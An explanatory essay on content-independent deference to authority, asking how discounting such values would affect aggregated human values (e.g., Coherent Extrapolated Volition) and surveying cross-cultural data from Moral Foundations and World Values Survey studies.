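# How common authority and obedience values are across cultures, and what discounting them would do to an aggregate of human values

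## What is content-independent deference, and why might someone discount it?

Content-independent deference is the wish, or the felt duty, to do what an authority says because the authority says it, whatever the instruction is. Suppose two women in the same parish do what their priest tells them, whether that is to fast on Fridays or to make up a quarrel with a neighbour. Anna obeys because, in her experience, the priest is usually right about how to live. Maria obeys because he is the priest. They might behave the same way for years, but if they learned that his advice had mostly been bad, Anna would stop following it and Maria would continue.

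Some proposals for combining everyone's values into a single set of aims, including some for what a very capable AI should pursue, would give Maria's wish less weight or none. How much that matters depends on how many people are like her and how much of what they care about takes this form.

### What makes a reason content-independent

The term "content-independent" comes from legal philosophy, where philosophers have long debated whether citizens have a duty to obey the law simply because it is the law. H. L. A. Hart started from Thomas Hobbes's remark that a person who commands expects his own will to be reason enough. In *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad*, the Spanish translation of a 1982 essay, Hart (1997) drew two features of commands from this remark. A command is peremptory, because the speaker means it to replace the hearer's own weighing of the act rather than be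 one more consideration in it. It is also content-independent, because the same superior can give orders that have nothing in common and still mean each of them to be a reason for doing the thing ordered.

Hart wrote that the command should carry its force "independently of the nature or character of the actions" it calls for. Joseph Raz, who built an influential theory of authority on similar ideas, wrote that a reason is content-independent when there is "no direct connection between the reason and the action" it supports. *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?* (Flanigan, 2020) presents both definitions and explains that, for law, content-independent reasons are reasons to do what the law demands, whatever it demands.

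"Direct connection" is vague, but Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* offers a test that makes it precise. A parent tells a child to go to bed and, when she asks why, answers, "Because I told you to." The child would have an equally strong reason to obey if the parent had told her to eat her peas, but no such reason if a stranger had told her to go to bed. The order's content determines which act she has a reason to do, but whether she has that reason, and how strong it is, depends on who gave the order.

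Much of this literature is a debate about whether laws create content-independent reasons. In *Are Legal Rules Content-Independent Reasons?*, Noam Gur separates this evaluative question from the descriptive question of what reasons people assume there are when they take part in a practice such as law. Only the descriptive question matters for counting how many people defer, because Maria defers to her priest whether or not she ought to.

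### Unlimited, bounded and derived deference

Maria's deference to the priest is unlimited if she would obey any order he gave, even one to injure the neighbour, and bounded if she would refuse that order but obeys him in other things. Hart allowed that people may accept a superior's word whatever the order, or only within certain fields of conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003), a person can obey in the full sense without treating the authority's say-so as a reason that nothing could defeat. Flanigan notes that writers on the subject usually allow exceptions, such as for grossly immoral demands.

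Bounded deference may seem incoherent, because if the priest's word counts whatever he says, it is odd that it should stop counting when he says something monstrous. Adams takes this worry seriously because he agrees with others that content-independence has no degrees. He answers that a monstrous order reveals something about the person who gives it. He argues that a government that brought back slavery would show such bad judgment that it would lose its authority altogether, so its later orders would not bind either.

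That solution relies on Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when people act better by following it than by following their own judgment. It does not describe everyone whose deference has limits. Maria may refuse to hurt the neighbour and still fast on Friday. Her deference is limited whether a stronger duty outweighed the priest's word, which Adams also allows, or she never thought his word covered violence.

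Anna's deference is derived. She obeys the priest for a further reason, and stops obeying when that reason fails. Hart listed many such reasons. People may think the commands serve everyone's interests or coordinate what different people do. They may want to behave as others do, or hope for a reward. Or they may find it too dangerous to work out afresh, at every order, whether disobedience is worth the risk of punishment. Hart also thought it was not absurd that someone might, like Maria, have no further reason beyond a wish to please or satisfaction in making the superior's will her own.

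Derived deference can look content-independent from day to day. Anna does not check each of the priest's instructions, because the point of having a reliable adviser is not having to. The order to injure the neighbour may not reveal the difference between her and Maria either. If Maria's deference has limits, she refuses because the order crosses one of them, while Anna refuses because a priest who orders such a thing is plainly a poor guide. A questionnaire that covers only harmful orders will then classify them the same way.

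Respect differs from deference. A parishioner may stand when the priest enters, use his title, hear him out and then do as she likes. Courtesy is closer to deference, because a request works somewhat like an order. People pass the salt or open the window because a friend asked. Adams counts requests and promises among the sources of content-independent reasons, and he includes a cup given by a loved one. The fact that they gave it to you can be a reason to drink from it whatever is in it, though poison would outweigh that reason. But a request leaves the hearer free to weigh it and say no, while someone giving a command intends to end that weighing.

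| Attitude to the priest | He proves a poor guide | He orders an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Derived deference | Stops obeying | Probably refuses, and trusts him less |
| Bounded deference | Goes on obeying | Refuses, if harm lies outside her limits |
| Unlimited deference | Goes on obeying | Obeys |
| Respect or courtesy only | May stay polite | Refuses |

### Combining what people want

Value aggregation means combining many people's values or preferences into one ranking or decision. An election is a crude form of it. The Arbital web page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a smaller example, in which two people ask you for juice and you can bring only one kind. You bring a kind they both like, if there is one. Otherwise, you look for a kind that one of them likes and the other can tolerate, and you toss a coin to decide who gets their favourite. Any such procedure has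 to settle whose wants count, how much they count, and which of those wants to include. Discounting deference is a decision about which wants to include.

Many proposals would aggregate extrapolated preferences, which are what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Suppose a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring lemonade because your friend would have asked for it after looking inside. In an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred wants the diamond, and box A was only his guess about where to find it.

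Yudkowsky (2004) joined the two ideas in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. The AI should first work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It should then act where those wishes agree. A wish counts for more when strong feeling or a settled philosophy supports it, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

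He called the scheme provisional at the time and said he might scrap it within a year. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, he added that humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not try to implement it. The scheme is still a useful example because it spells out what it would involve to filter people's wants before adding them up.

### The restated desire

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to resolve many disagreements, because many rest on factual errors, poor reasoning, or impulses people would rather not have.

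A man says, "This book is infallible, so I do what it says." He wants to obey the book because he believes it is infallible, and a filter for error can test that belief. If the book gives two different dates for the same event, at least one is wrong, so the book is not infallible. A man who knew this and reasoned consistently would give up the belief. He would then stop wanting to obey the book, just as Fred stops wanting box A once he learns where the diamond is.

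His brother says only, "I want to do whatever this book says." He makes no claim about the book's accuracy. When he is shown the two dates, he agrees that one of them is wrong, but he still wants to do what the book says. New facts can't prove this desire wrong, because it doesn't describe the world.

Requiring the brother's values to be consistent would also do little to change his deference. If two passages command opposite things, he can add a rule that the later one wins. If the book's commands clash with his love for his family, he only has to decide which comes first. Yudkowsky described a person who refuses to hear that box A might be empty but would still be indignant to find it so. He called such a volition muddled and gave muddled wishes less force. But the brother is not muddled, since no discovery about the book would disappoint him.

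Yudkowsky's scheme also checks whether the person wants to have the want. In another of his examples, Fred hates a man named Steve and decides to kill him, even though Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. A better-informed and less hateful Fred would be horrified, so the extrapolation leaves the killing out. The brother may pass this test easily. He is glad to be someone who follows the book, perhaps more than he is glad of anything else about himself, and under Yudkowsky's rules such a settled conviction gives his wish more weight. The filter would then have removed one man's obedience and kept the other's, even though both men lead the same life.

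However, rewording a desire is not enough to keep it from being discounted. Extrapolation relies on a model of the person's mind, and what he says he wants is only one piece of evidence about it. Fred tells himself that he wants to kill Steve to protect other people, but the model would show that his motive is hatred. Similarly, if the first man borrowed his brother's sentence but would give up the book on learning that it was fallible, a good enough model would show that. The restated desire is a problem only when it is sincere, in people who would keep obeying even after losing the belief that may have led them to obey, and how many such people exist is an empirical question.

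When Yudkowsky discusses scripture, he considers the other sort of believer. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They agree to extrapolate the values of all humanity, partly because they expect that people who knew enough would see the truth of Islam. A programmer with the brother's commitment might not expect this, and would then lack that reason to agree.

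### What a discount would do

Anyone who still wants the brother's commitment to count for less needs a reason other than error. One option is a discount, a rule that gives a kind of preference less weight in the aggregate, or none. If each person has 100 points to spread over everything they care about, and the brother puts 30 on following the book, a discount of one half leaves him 15 there and a full discount leaves him none. The designer must then decide whether the brother may spend the lost points on other things he wants.

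A rule that discounts content-independent deference applies whenever a person wants whatever an authority, such as a book, tells him to want, whether it commands charity or cruelty. Its supporters can argue, among other things, that an authority with many followers would otherwise have its views counted many times, and its critics can answer that the rule denies the followers a say.

The philosopher Paul Markwick objected, as Flanigan reports, that nearly every reason seems to pass the usual test for content-independence. A person who wants to do whatever causes the least suffering, for instance, also has a want that doesn't specify the action. A discount on every want of the form "whatever X" would therefore apply to utilitarians as well as the devout. Adams replies that the idea applies only where there is something like a speech act, which has a content distinct from itself. This excludes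 the utilitarian's want, because suffering is not a speech act, but it doesn't exclude promises and requests. A discount aimed at obedience therefore has to specify the commands of an authority, or it will also reduce the weight given to a person's wish to keep her word.

The literature on coherent extrapolated volition already contains a related filter. Arbital describes a fallback in case most of extrapolated humanity would accept, for instance, a world where they could create artificial people and hurt them. The AI would rerun the extrapolation without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if those people held unchecked power. This filter might leave Maria's volition unchanged, since she cares about her neighbours. In 2004, Yudkowsky strongly disliked the further step of weighting people's volitions by wisdom and kindness, because it "smacks of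 disenfranchisement".

A discount on deference would change little if few people resemble Maria, but if many do, it would override a large part of what people value on the judgment of whoever wrote the rule. Surveys about authority and obedience can help estimate how many do, but what their results show depends on which attitude each question measures. A father who agrees that children should learn obedience may be thinking of road safety, and a woman who calls respect for elders a moral matter may be thinking of manners. Anna needs no discount, because extrapolation already replaces her trust in the priest with the good things she trusts him to know about. Counting people like her as Marias would therefore overstate how much the discount removes.

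## How strongly do people in different cultures treat authority as a moral matter?

Much of the cross-cultural evidence on authority comes from studies based on Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. According to the theory, people judge right and wrong through several separate kinds of intuition, which cultures develop to different degrees. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Suppose a teenager swears at his deaf grandfather, who doesn't notice. Someone who judges only by care may see nothing wrong, because nobody was hurt, but someone who also judges by authority will think the boy did wrong, because he owes his grandfather respect.

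Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, define the authority foundation as intuitions about deferring to legitimate authorities and defending traditions, which people see as sources of stability. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) This definition covers much more than Maria's wish to do whatever her priest tells her. It also includes a further reason to defer, the stability of society, and deference for that reason is derived.

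### Can scores from different countries be compared?

To compare countries, researchers need a questionnaire with measurement invariance, which makes scores from different populations comparable. Suppose a Kenyan woman and a Swiss woman respect their elders equally, but a statement about learning from elders sounds like a proverb in one translation and a school slogan in the other. If the Kenyan woman rates it 5 and the Swiss woman rates it 3, the difference comes from the wording.

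The first Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-1), from 2011, did badly on this test. Atari and colleagues cite a study of its 20-item short form in 27 countries, which found that national average scores could not be compared. In each of the first nine countries, the five-foundation model implied a correlation above 1 between at least two foundations. Real correlations cannot exceed 1, so the students who took part probably did not distinguish some of the concerns that the model treats as separate. The short form and a fixed order of questions may have worsened the results. But *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, also found little evidence that the MFQ-1's structure holds outside the West.

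Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached the opposite conclusion with data from 30 societies, finding the same five foundations in WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures. But the items' loadings, which measure how closely answers to an item track its foundation, differed between the two groups. Their result therefore supports the claim that people everywhere have at least five moral concerns, but it doesn't justify comparing a Kenyan average with a Swiss one. Atari and colleagues also object to sorting the world's societies into two groups, which hides differences within each.

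Atari and colleagues wrote 116 candidate statements for the revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, and tested them in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They split fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit), giving six foundations, and kept 36 statements, six for each foundation. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). In May 2021, 3,902 people in 19 other nations completed the questionnaire, about 205 in each. The researchers recruited them through online panels, with quotas for age, gender and political orientation.

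They then tested comparability with a method called alignment. They fitted the same six-foundation model in every nation, letting each item's loading and intercept vary. The intercept is the rating that a person with a given level of the underlying concern would start from. They then searched for the solution in which most of these values were nearly equal across nations and only a few differed a lot. By convention, up to 25% may differ. For authority, none of the loadings and 16.7% of the intercepts differed, so the national averages are roughly comparable. Purity failed, with 39.5% of its intercepts differing.

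Alignment is a lenient test, because it tolerates some mismatch. But the MFQ-2 had already passed a test that the MFQ-1 often failed, since the same broad structure fitted all 19 nations tolerably well. Newer studies mostly support that structure. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reports six robust foundations among more than 1,000 trainee teachers in Ghana. Cantarero, Wnęk and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality as a predictor of utilitarian sacrifices*, found an acceptable fit in Poland. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026), in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, have published a plan to test the questionnaire there on about 1,200 people. *The immorality of too much money* (2025) covers 20 nations, but its reliability figures for Argentina and Belgium are identical to those from 2023, so it appears to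 reuse the same respondents.

### What the six authority items measure

A person's authority score is the average of six ratings, and most of the six statements have little to do with obeying anyone.

One statement is that societies should cherish their traditional values. A woman who wants her village to keep its harvest festival can agree with this without deferring to anybody, because nobody has given her a command. Another statement is that most traditions help to keep society orderly. This is a belief about what traditions do, and a person who follows traditions because they help to keep society orderly has derived deference.

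Agreeing that "We all need to learn from our elders" is close to Anna's attitude to her priest. Elders have seen a lot, so it makes sense to listen to them, but someone can learn from a grandmother and then ignore her advice. The statement that a strong leader is good for society is also a judgment about results. A man might agree because he thinks a country needs someone to coordinate it, and still have no wish to do whatever that leader says.

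The statement that obedience to parents is an important virtue comes closest to expressing support for deference regardless of what is ordered, because it praises obedience itself without giving a further reason. But one respondent may be picturing a six-year-old told to stay out of a busy road, and another a grown woman whose father has chosen her husband. Either may also have limits in mind, or think that parents deserve obedience only because they usually know best.

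The remaining statement is that respect for authority is one of the most important values to teach children. For some people, respect for authority means obeying police officers, and for others it means being polite to teachers.

None of the six statements covers an order that the respondent thinks is wrong, so the score can't distinguish unlimited deference from limited deference, or reliably distinguish either from no deference. Someone who rates the statements about traditions, elders and leaders at 5 and those about obedience and respect at 1 gets an authority score of 3.67, the national average in both Argentina and Chile. Someone with the opposite answers gets 2.33, which is lower than any of the 19 national averages. Few people answer this extremely, because those who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, but the score alone can't show which statements a person agreed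 with.

Some evidence suggests that the authority score reflects submission. In a separate, mostly American sample, Atari and colleagues found that it correlated at .69 with right-wing authoritarianism, a scale that combines submission to established authorities, hostility toward people those authorities condemn, and conventional values. However, purity scores correlated with the same scale at .73, although the purity items are about things like chastity and foul language. Conventional values may therefore explain much of the authority score's correlation with the scale.

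Some statements that didn't make the final questionnaire are closer to the question of who defers. Atari and colleagues give the average ratings in their supplement for 491 Americans, 380 Indians and 100 Iranians:

| Statement (shortened) | United States | India | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach children respect for authority | 3.13 | 3.87 | 2.13 |
| Obedience to parents is a virtue | 3.26 | 4.19 | 3.07 |
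| Trust the judgment of the proper authorities (dropped) | 2.53 | 3.64 | 2.21 |
| Employees should do what bosses say, if legal (dropped) | 2.89 | 3.29 | 3.30 |

The Iranians gave respect for authority one of the lowest ratings in the table, but they were as willing as the Indians to say that employees should obey their bosses. The researchers recruited them through social media, so they aren't a representative sample of Iranians. Even so, their answers suggest that people don't have one general attitude to authority. For example, an Iranian who distrusts officials may see nothing wrong with following a manager's instructions.

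The researchers also dropped a statement that it is sometimes justified to rebel against authorities. In an earlier sample, 494 Americans rated it 3.48 on average and 346 Indians rated it 3.42, although the Indians rated teaching respect for authority almost a point higher than the Americans did. Americans with high MFQ-1 authority scores were much less likely to accept rebellion (a correlation of −.50), but among the Indians the two were almost unrelated (.03). This may be partly because the Indian participants tended to agree with statements in general, since they gave higher ratings to most of them, including some that conflict with each other. Even so, the results count against reading a high authority score as a commitment to obey.

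### Scores in 19 nations

The average authority score is above the scale's midpoint of 3 in every nation except Japan. The table lists Atari and colleagues' average scores for authority and care, from the highest authority score to the lowest.

| Nation | Authority | Care | Authority minus care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 4.21 | 4.32 | −0.11 |
| Egypt | 4.18 | 4.38 | −0.20 |
| Kenya | 4.07 | 4.20 | −0.13 |
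| Saudi Arabia | 4.07 | 4.24 | −0.17 |
| South Africa | 4.00 | 4.21 | −0.21 |
| Morocco | 3.95 | 4.21 | −0.26 |
| Mexico | 3.94 | 3.77 | +0.17 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.91 | 4.01 | −0.10 |
| France | 3.88 | 4.08 | −0.20 |
| Colombia | 3.84 | 3.83 | +0.01 |
| Peru | 3.81 | 3.62 | +0.19 |
| Belgium | 3.70 | 3.91 | −0.21 |
| Russia | 3.68 | 3.96 | −0.28 |
| Argentina | 3.67 | 3.84 | −0.17 |
| Chile | 3.67 | 3.77 | −0.10 |
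| Switzerland | 3.52 | 3.95 | −0.43 |
| Ireland | 3.49 | 4.01 | −0.52 |
| New Zealand | 3.48 | 3.84 | −0.36 |
| Japan | 2.67 | 3.03 | −0.36 |

Care scores higher than authority in 16 of the 19 nations, usually by a small margin. Authority scores clearly higher in Mexico and Peru, and the two are practically equal in Colombia. The size of the gap depends partly on wording, since almost anyone can agree that it is good to care for people who have suffered. Differences in the gap between countries are more informative. Authority scores almost as high as care in Nigeria but half a point lower in Ireland.

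Japanese respondents gave the lowest average ratings for authority, but also for care, equality, proportionality and loyalty, which suggests that they use the scale more cautiously than others. The gap between their average ratings for care and authority is the same as New Zealand's. But caution may not fully explain their low rating for authority, because few Japanese people list obedience among the qualities children should learn, even though Japan's social norms are fairly strict.

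Authority scores don't follow a simple divide between the West and everyone else. France, for example, scores higher than Colombia and Peru. Atari and colleagues had an index of cultural distance from the United States for 14 of the 19 nations, with New Zealand the closest and Egypt the furthest. Greater distance went with higher authority scores, but the correlation was only .15, about the same as for care (.16) and much weaker than for purity (.43). If distaste for authority were the main difference between Western morality and others, the correlation for authority should have been among the strongest.

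Differences within nations are also large. In New Zealand, the standard deviation of the authority score is 0.87, which is more than the gap between New Zealand's average and Nigeria's. Many New Zealanders therefore score higher than many Nigerians, and a national average is a poor guide to any one person's score.

### Religion

The gap on authority between religious and non-religious people is wider than most gaps between nations. Muslims averaged 4.03 and Christians 3.95, while people with no religion averaged 3.26.

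Some of the difference between religious groups reflects where people live. Almost half of the Japanese respondents had no religion, for example, so Japan's low ratings pull down the non-religious average. However, when Atari and colleagues allowed for both nation and religious affiliation, people with higher authority scores still tended to be more religious. Religiosity was much more strongly linked to purity. Their test of whether scores can be compared across religious groups gave mixed results, and they advise caution about the differences.

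None of the six authority items mentions God, clergy or scripture. The religious gap therefore shows that believers care more about tradition, parents and respect, but it gives little evidence of whether they would always obey a priest or a holy book. Two believers could answer all six items identically even if one follows scripture because she thinks it is wise and the other would follow it regardless.

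### What it means that authority is "central"

Atari and colleagues also measured how strongly scores on each pair of foundations were correlated, positively or negatively, in each nation, after allowing for the other four foundations. A foundation's centrality is the total strength of its correlations with the others. Authority was the most central foundation in 14 of the 19 nations. Loyalty was the most central in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco.

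Centrality measures how closely authority scores are associated with other scores, not how much people value authority, so this finding doesn't show that authority is the most important part of most people's morality. Authority was the most central foundation in Japan, even though Japan had the lowest average authority score of any country. It was not the most central in Egypt, which had the second-highest average.

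Centrality also doesn't show that respect for authority causes the other concerns. A strict upbringing might make someone care about authority, loyalty and purity together. Overlap between questions may also contribute to authority's centrality. Four statements written for other foundations were more closely related to authority than to their own foundations. One of them was about being happy when people are recognized on their merits, which has little to do with obedience.

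### Who is missing from the samples

India and China, which together have about a third of the world's people, are not among the 19 nations. The earlier Indian sample partly fills the gap. Averaging its ratings of the six final items gives an authority score of about 4.0, the same as South Africa's, but the participants were recruited on a survey website and may differ a lot from the rest of the country. The researchers also surveyed 517 people in China, but they used a longer list of authority items, so the results aren't comparable with the scores in the table.

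The United States and the United Kingdom are also missing. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates, 2026) reports average authority scores of 3.01 for Americans and 3.16 for Britons. Among the 19 nations, only Japan scores lower. The gap between care and authority is about 1.0 in the United States and 0.8 in the United Kingdom, far wider than in any of the 19. A researcher who relied on American participants, as much of psychology has done, would therefore underestimate how widely people treat authority as a moral matter. Older people scored higher in both countries, but a single survey can't show whether people come to value authority as they age or whether younger generations value it less.

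Everyone in the 19 nations also answered online. Quotas for age and gender can't bring in people who lack internet access or would struggle to read the questions, and respondents in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa had to answer in English. If people with less schooling care more about authority, the true averages in those countries are even higher than the survey found. Atari and colleagues also note that their samples included nobody from small subsistence communities whose members deal mainly with kin.

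### Deference to superiors in 60 societies

Anthropologists' written accounts do cover such communities. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behavior: deferring to superiors, helping kin, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting prior possession. Every judgment they found was positive. Most of the seven behaviors appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region of the world.

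This makes it unlikely that only a few cultures morally approve of deference. But an ethnography usually describes what a society praises, not how many of its members agree or how much they care. For example, a village may honor obedience in sons even if half the sons privately disagree that it is a virtue.

Deference in Curry and colleagues' theory also differs from following orders. The theory, morality-as-cooperation, treats moral rules as solutions to recurring problems of living together, such as conflict over food, territory or mates. If two men want the same fishing spot and one clearly outranks the other, both avoid a fight when the lower-ranked man gives way, but giving way doesn't commit him to doing whatever the other man says. The theory treats leadership and tradition as solutions to a different problem, coordinating a group, whereas the MFQ-2 combines obedience, leaders and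 traditions into one score.

People may follow a rule for reasons other than its usefulness to their group. Deference to priests might have spread because it prevented quarrels, even if Maria defers to a priest only because he is the priest. The theory can therefore explain why her attitude exists without implying that her deference derives from a wish to prevent quarrels.

Curry and colleagues predict that people will approve of disobedience when it serves some larger form of cooperation, as when an employee disobeys her boss to report a crime. If they are right, even societies that praise deference to superiors will often praise the person who refuses an order.

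## How many people want children to be obedient and authority respected?

The World Values Survey is the best source on how many people value obedience. Since 1981, its researchers have asked national samples of adults in almost 120 societies a common set of questions. The survey has completed seven waves, the latest from 2017 to 2022 with India added in 2023, and began an eighth in 2024. Many of the European figures come from a sister project, the European Values Study. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* combines the two and contains answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and territories.

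Four of the questions concern obedience or authority. They ask which qualities children should learn, whether more respect for authority would be a good thing, whether parents deserve love and respect whatever their faults, and whether obeying rulers is essential to democracy. None asks whether the respondent would follow a particular order.

### How researchers choose whom to ask

Each team aims for a sample that resembles its country's adult population, but the methods vary. The World Values Survey's *WV6_Results_By_Country* (2018), the official tables for the 2010–14 wave, describes each team's method. In Argentina, researchers chose places at random, down to single city blocks. Interviewers started at one corner of the block and tried the fifth household, then the next one if that failed. In Armenia, the team drew households from the electricity company's customer list and interviewed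 the adult with the most recent birthday, so that the sample wouldn't include too many of the people who usually answer the door. The Australian team posted questionnaires to 5,000 people on the electoral roll, and 1,477 sent them back.

Most national samples have between 1,000 and 2,500 people, which gives a margin of error from random sampling of about two or three percentage points. That margin doesn't account for any differences between the Australians who filled in the questionnaire and those who didn't.

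Differences in how the survey was conducted probably explain little of the gap between Nigeria and Japan. In the latest wave, Nigerians spoke to an interviewer while Japanese respondents filled in a form by themselves, which may have made Nigerian parents more likely to give the answer that made them look like good parents. But interviewers also questioned people in China and South Korea face to face, and hardly anyone there chose obedience.

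### Obedience in children

Interviewers show people a list of eleven qualities that children can learn at home and ask, "Which, if any, do you consider to be especially important?" People may choose up to five. The qualities are obedience, good manners, tolerance and respect for others, responsibility, hard work, independence, determination, unselfishness, imagination, thrift and religious faith. *Which country shares your parenting values?* (Bi, Shell and Dennis, 2014) points out that all adults answer, whether or not they have children.

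King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023) gives the results for 24 countries, which have almost half of the world's people between them.

| Chose obedience | Countries (%) |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | Japan 3, South Korea 5, China 6, Sweden 7 |
| 10–19% | United Kingdom 12, Germany 12, Canada 15, Norway 17, Russia 19, Australia 19 |
| 20–29% | United States 21, Poland 21, Italy 23, Greece 26, France 26 |
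| 30–39% | Indonesia 32, Philippines 33, Iran 34, Morocco 36 |
| 40–49% | Spain 41, Brazil 43 |
| 50% or more | Egypt 56, Mexico 57, Nigeria 58 |

The average of the 24 national figures is 26%. If people picked five qualities at random, 45% would pick obedience. Only Egypt, Mexico and Nigeria exceed that figure.

The Egyptian figure is probably a little too high. The Egyptian shares for all eleven qualities add up to 534%, so the average person named more than five, and some interviewers must have ignored the limit of five. The Mexican and Nigerian shares each add up to just under 500%, which is consistent with the limit.

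The three countries where the smallest shares of respondents chose obedience are all in East Asia. In China, 79% chose independence, a larger share than in any of the other countries except Norway. Respondents in Spain chose obedience more often than those in Indonesia or Iran. These results contradict the common view that Eastern countries value obedience more and independence less than Western ones.

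Part of the confusion may come from conflating family duty with obedience. In China, 98% of people say adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, compared with 40% in the United States. But a Chinese man who feels obliged to take in his aging mother may not feel obliged to take the job she picked for him.

Religion doesn't explain the pattern well either. In Indonesia, 75% of people chose religious faith but only 32% chose obedience, while in Spain 15% chose faith and 41% chose obedience. Some believers may choose faith instead of obedience. A mother who does whatever her priest says, for example, might choose faith, good manners, hard work, responsibility and unselfishness for her children, and so be counted among those who don't choose obedience.

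People who choose obedience as an important quality for children don't necessarily value obeying authority themselves. A father can insist that his children obey him and still refuse to take orders from anyone. In the survey, answers about obedience in children are almost unrelated to answers about following instructions at work.

### Countries outside the 24

The 24 countries include none in South Asia and only Nigeria in sub-Saharan Africa. In the World Values Survey, 51.5% of people in Ethiopia said in 2020 that obedience was especially important, compared with 49.5% in Pakistan in 2012 and only 19.2% in Bangladesh in 2002. Pakistan and Bangladesh both have large Muslim majorities and were one country until 1971, so the gap between them is another reason not to guess a country's answer from its region or religion.

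In India, 55.9% of people surveyed in 2006 chose obedience, but the official tables for the next wave give 89.9%. The 2006 figure is safer, because the later one looks unreliable. In that later wave, about 89% of Indians also chose tolerance, and 73.5% chose self-expression, the highest share of any country. Interviewers may have let people choose as many qualities as they liked, as some apparently did in Egypt.

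All three South Asian figures predate the survey's latest interviews, which took place in 2018 in Pakistan and Bangladesh and in 2023 in India. The 2023 interviews were in Hindi, which many Indians do not speak.

The 2010–14 tables cover many countries outside the 24, and obedience was very popular in some of them. In Haiti 84% of people chose it, as did 74% in Ghana and 70% in both Zimbabwe and Yemen. But only 17% chose it in Lebanon and 13% in Romania. Across the almost 90,000 people in that wave, 41.7% chose obedience, about the same as the 42.5% in the survey's 2005–09 wave. The 24-country average of 26% would therefore understate the figure for the world as a whole, though the lists of qualities also differed. The 2010–14 list left out good manners, the most popular quality in many countries, so people who would have chosen it could pick something else.

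An older Gallup poll shows how much the other options on a list affect the share of people who choose obedience. Gallup asked people in eight mainly Muslim countries to choose three qualities to teach their children from a list of seven that left out religious faith, hard work and good manners. Moore's *Qualities Islamic World Residents Want to Teach Their Children* reports that 71% of Pakistanis chose obedience, far more than in the World Values Survey. Pakistanis who would have chosen faith had to choose something else, and obedience may have seemed the closest option.

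### Respect for authority

In another question, World Values Survey respondents said whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be a good thing, a bad thing, or something they wouldn't mind. In the Netherlands, 62.8% said it would be good, compared with 40.9% in Czechia.

| Country and year | Good thing | Don't mind | Bad thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2018 | 69.3% | 15.8% | 6.3% |
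| Netherlands, 2022 | 62.8% | 18.8% | 6.7% |
| Chile, 2018 | 62.6% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| United States, 2017 | 55.4% | 31.9% | 12.1% |
| Malaysia, 2018 | 52.9% | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| Czechia, 2022 | 40.9% | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| Cyprus, 2019 | 40.8% | 33.7% | 17.2% |
| Ukraine, 2020 | 26.5% | 43.1% | 12.0% |
| Japan, 2019 | 1.8% | 16.7% | 80.6% |

People in some very different countries gave similar answers to the survey. Chile's figure is almost identical to that of the Netherlands, Malaysians answered much like Americans, and Cypriots answered much like Czechs.

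Respect for authority is usually much more popular than obedience in children. In the survey, 55% of Americans favored respect for authority, but only 21% chose obedience. In the Netherlands, 26% chose obedience in 2012, less than half the share who later wanted more respect for authority. Even in Egypt, where many people chose obedience, respect for authority had more support.

The main reason is probably that a Dutch woman can call respect for authority a good thing and also approve of every other change on the list. When she chooses qualities for children, she can pick only five, so choosing obedience means leaving out something like tolerance or independence. "Respect" also covers more than obedience does, and she may only mean that people should stop shouting at ambulance crews.

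The limited list is therefore the better guide to how much weight obedience would have in an aggregate, where each person's wants compete with one another. If the woman had 100 points to divide among everything she cares about, she might give only one to respect for authority. But the list doesn't measure weight exactly, because a person's first and fifth choices count the same.

Because the question is about "greater" respect for authority, someone who admires the police but thinks they already get enough respect may answer that she wouldn't mind either way. The question measures whether people want a change, so it can understate support for authority in countries where authority is already strong. In Ukraine, "don't mind" was the most common answer, and another 18% didn't know. Only 26.5% wanted more respect for authority, although 42% of Ukrainians had chosen obedience for children nine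 years earlier.

Japan is the clearest exception. Only 25 of the 1,353 respondents there thought more respect for authority would be good, while 1,091 thought it would be bad. Translation may explain part of this, if the Japanese wording makes people think of the powerful rather than of teachers, for example. But the result fits Japan's very low score on the authority foundation, and caution can't explain it, because people who are merely cautious would say they don't mind.

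### Parents and rulers

The question about parents has two statements to choose from. One is that people must always love and respect their parents, whatever the parents' qualities and faults. The other is that nobody has a duty to respect and love parents who haven't earned it. In the combined results for the 1995–98 wave on VoxDash, a website that charts survey data, 84% of about 70,600 people chose the first statement.

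In one way, this result is closer to Maria's attitude than any other in the survey. She would keep obeying her priest after learning that his advice was bad, and these people would keep respecting their parents after learning of their faults. But a daughter can respect her father and visit him every Sunday, and still marry the man he told her not to marry. The result shows that most people accept a duty that doesn't depend on merit, but it doesn't show whether they would follow orders.

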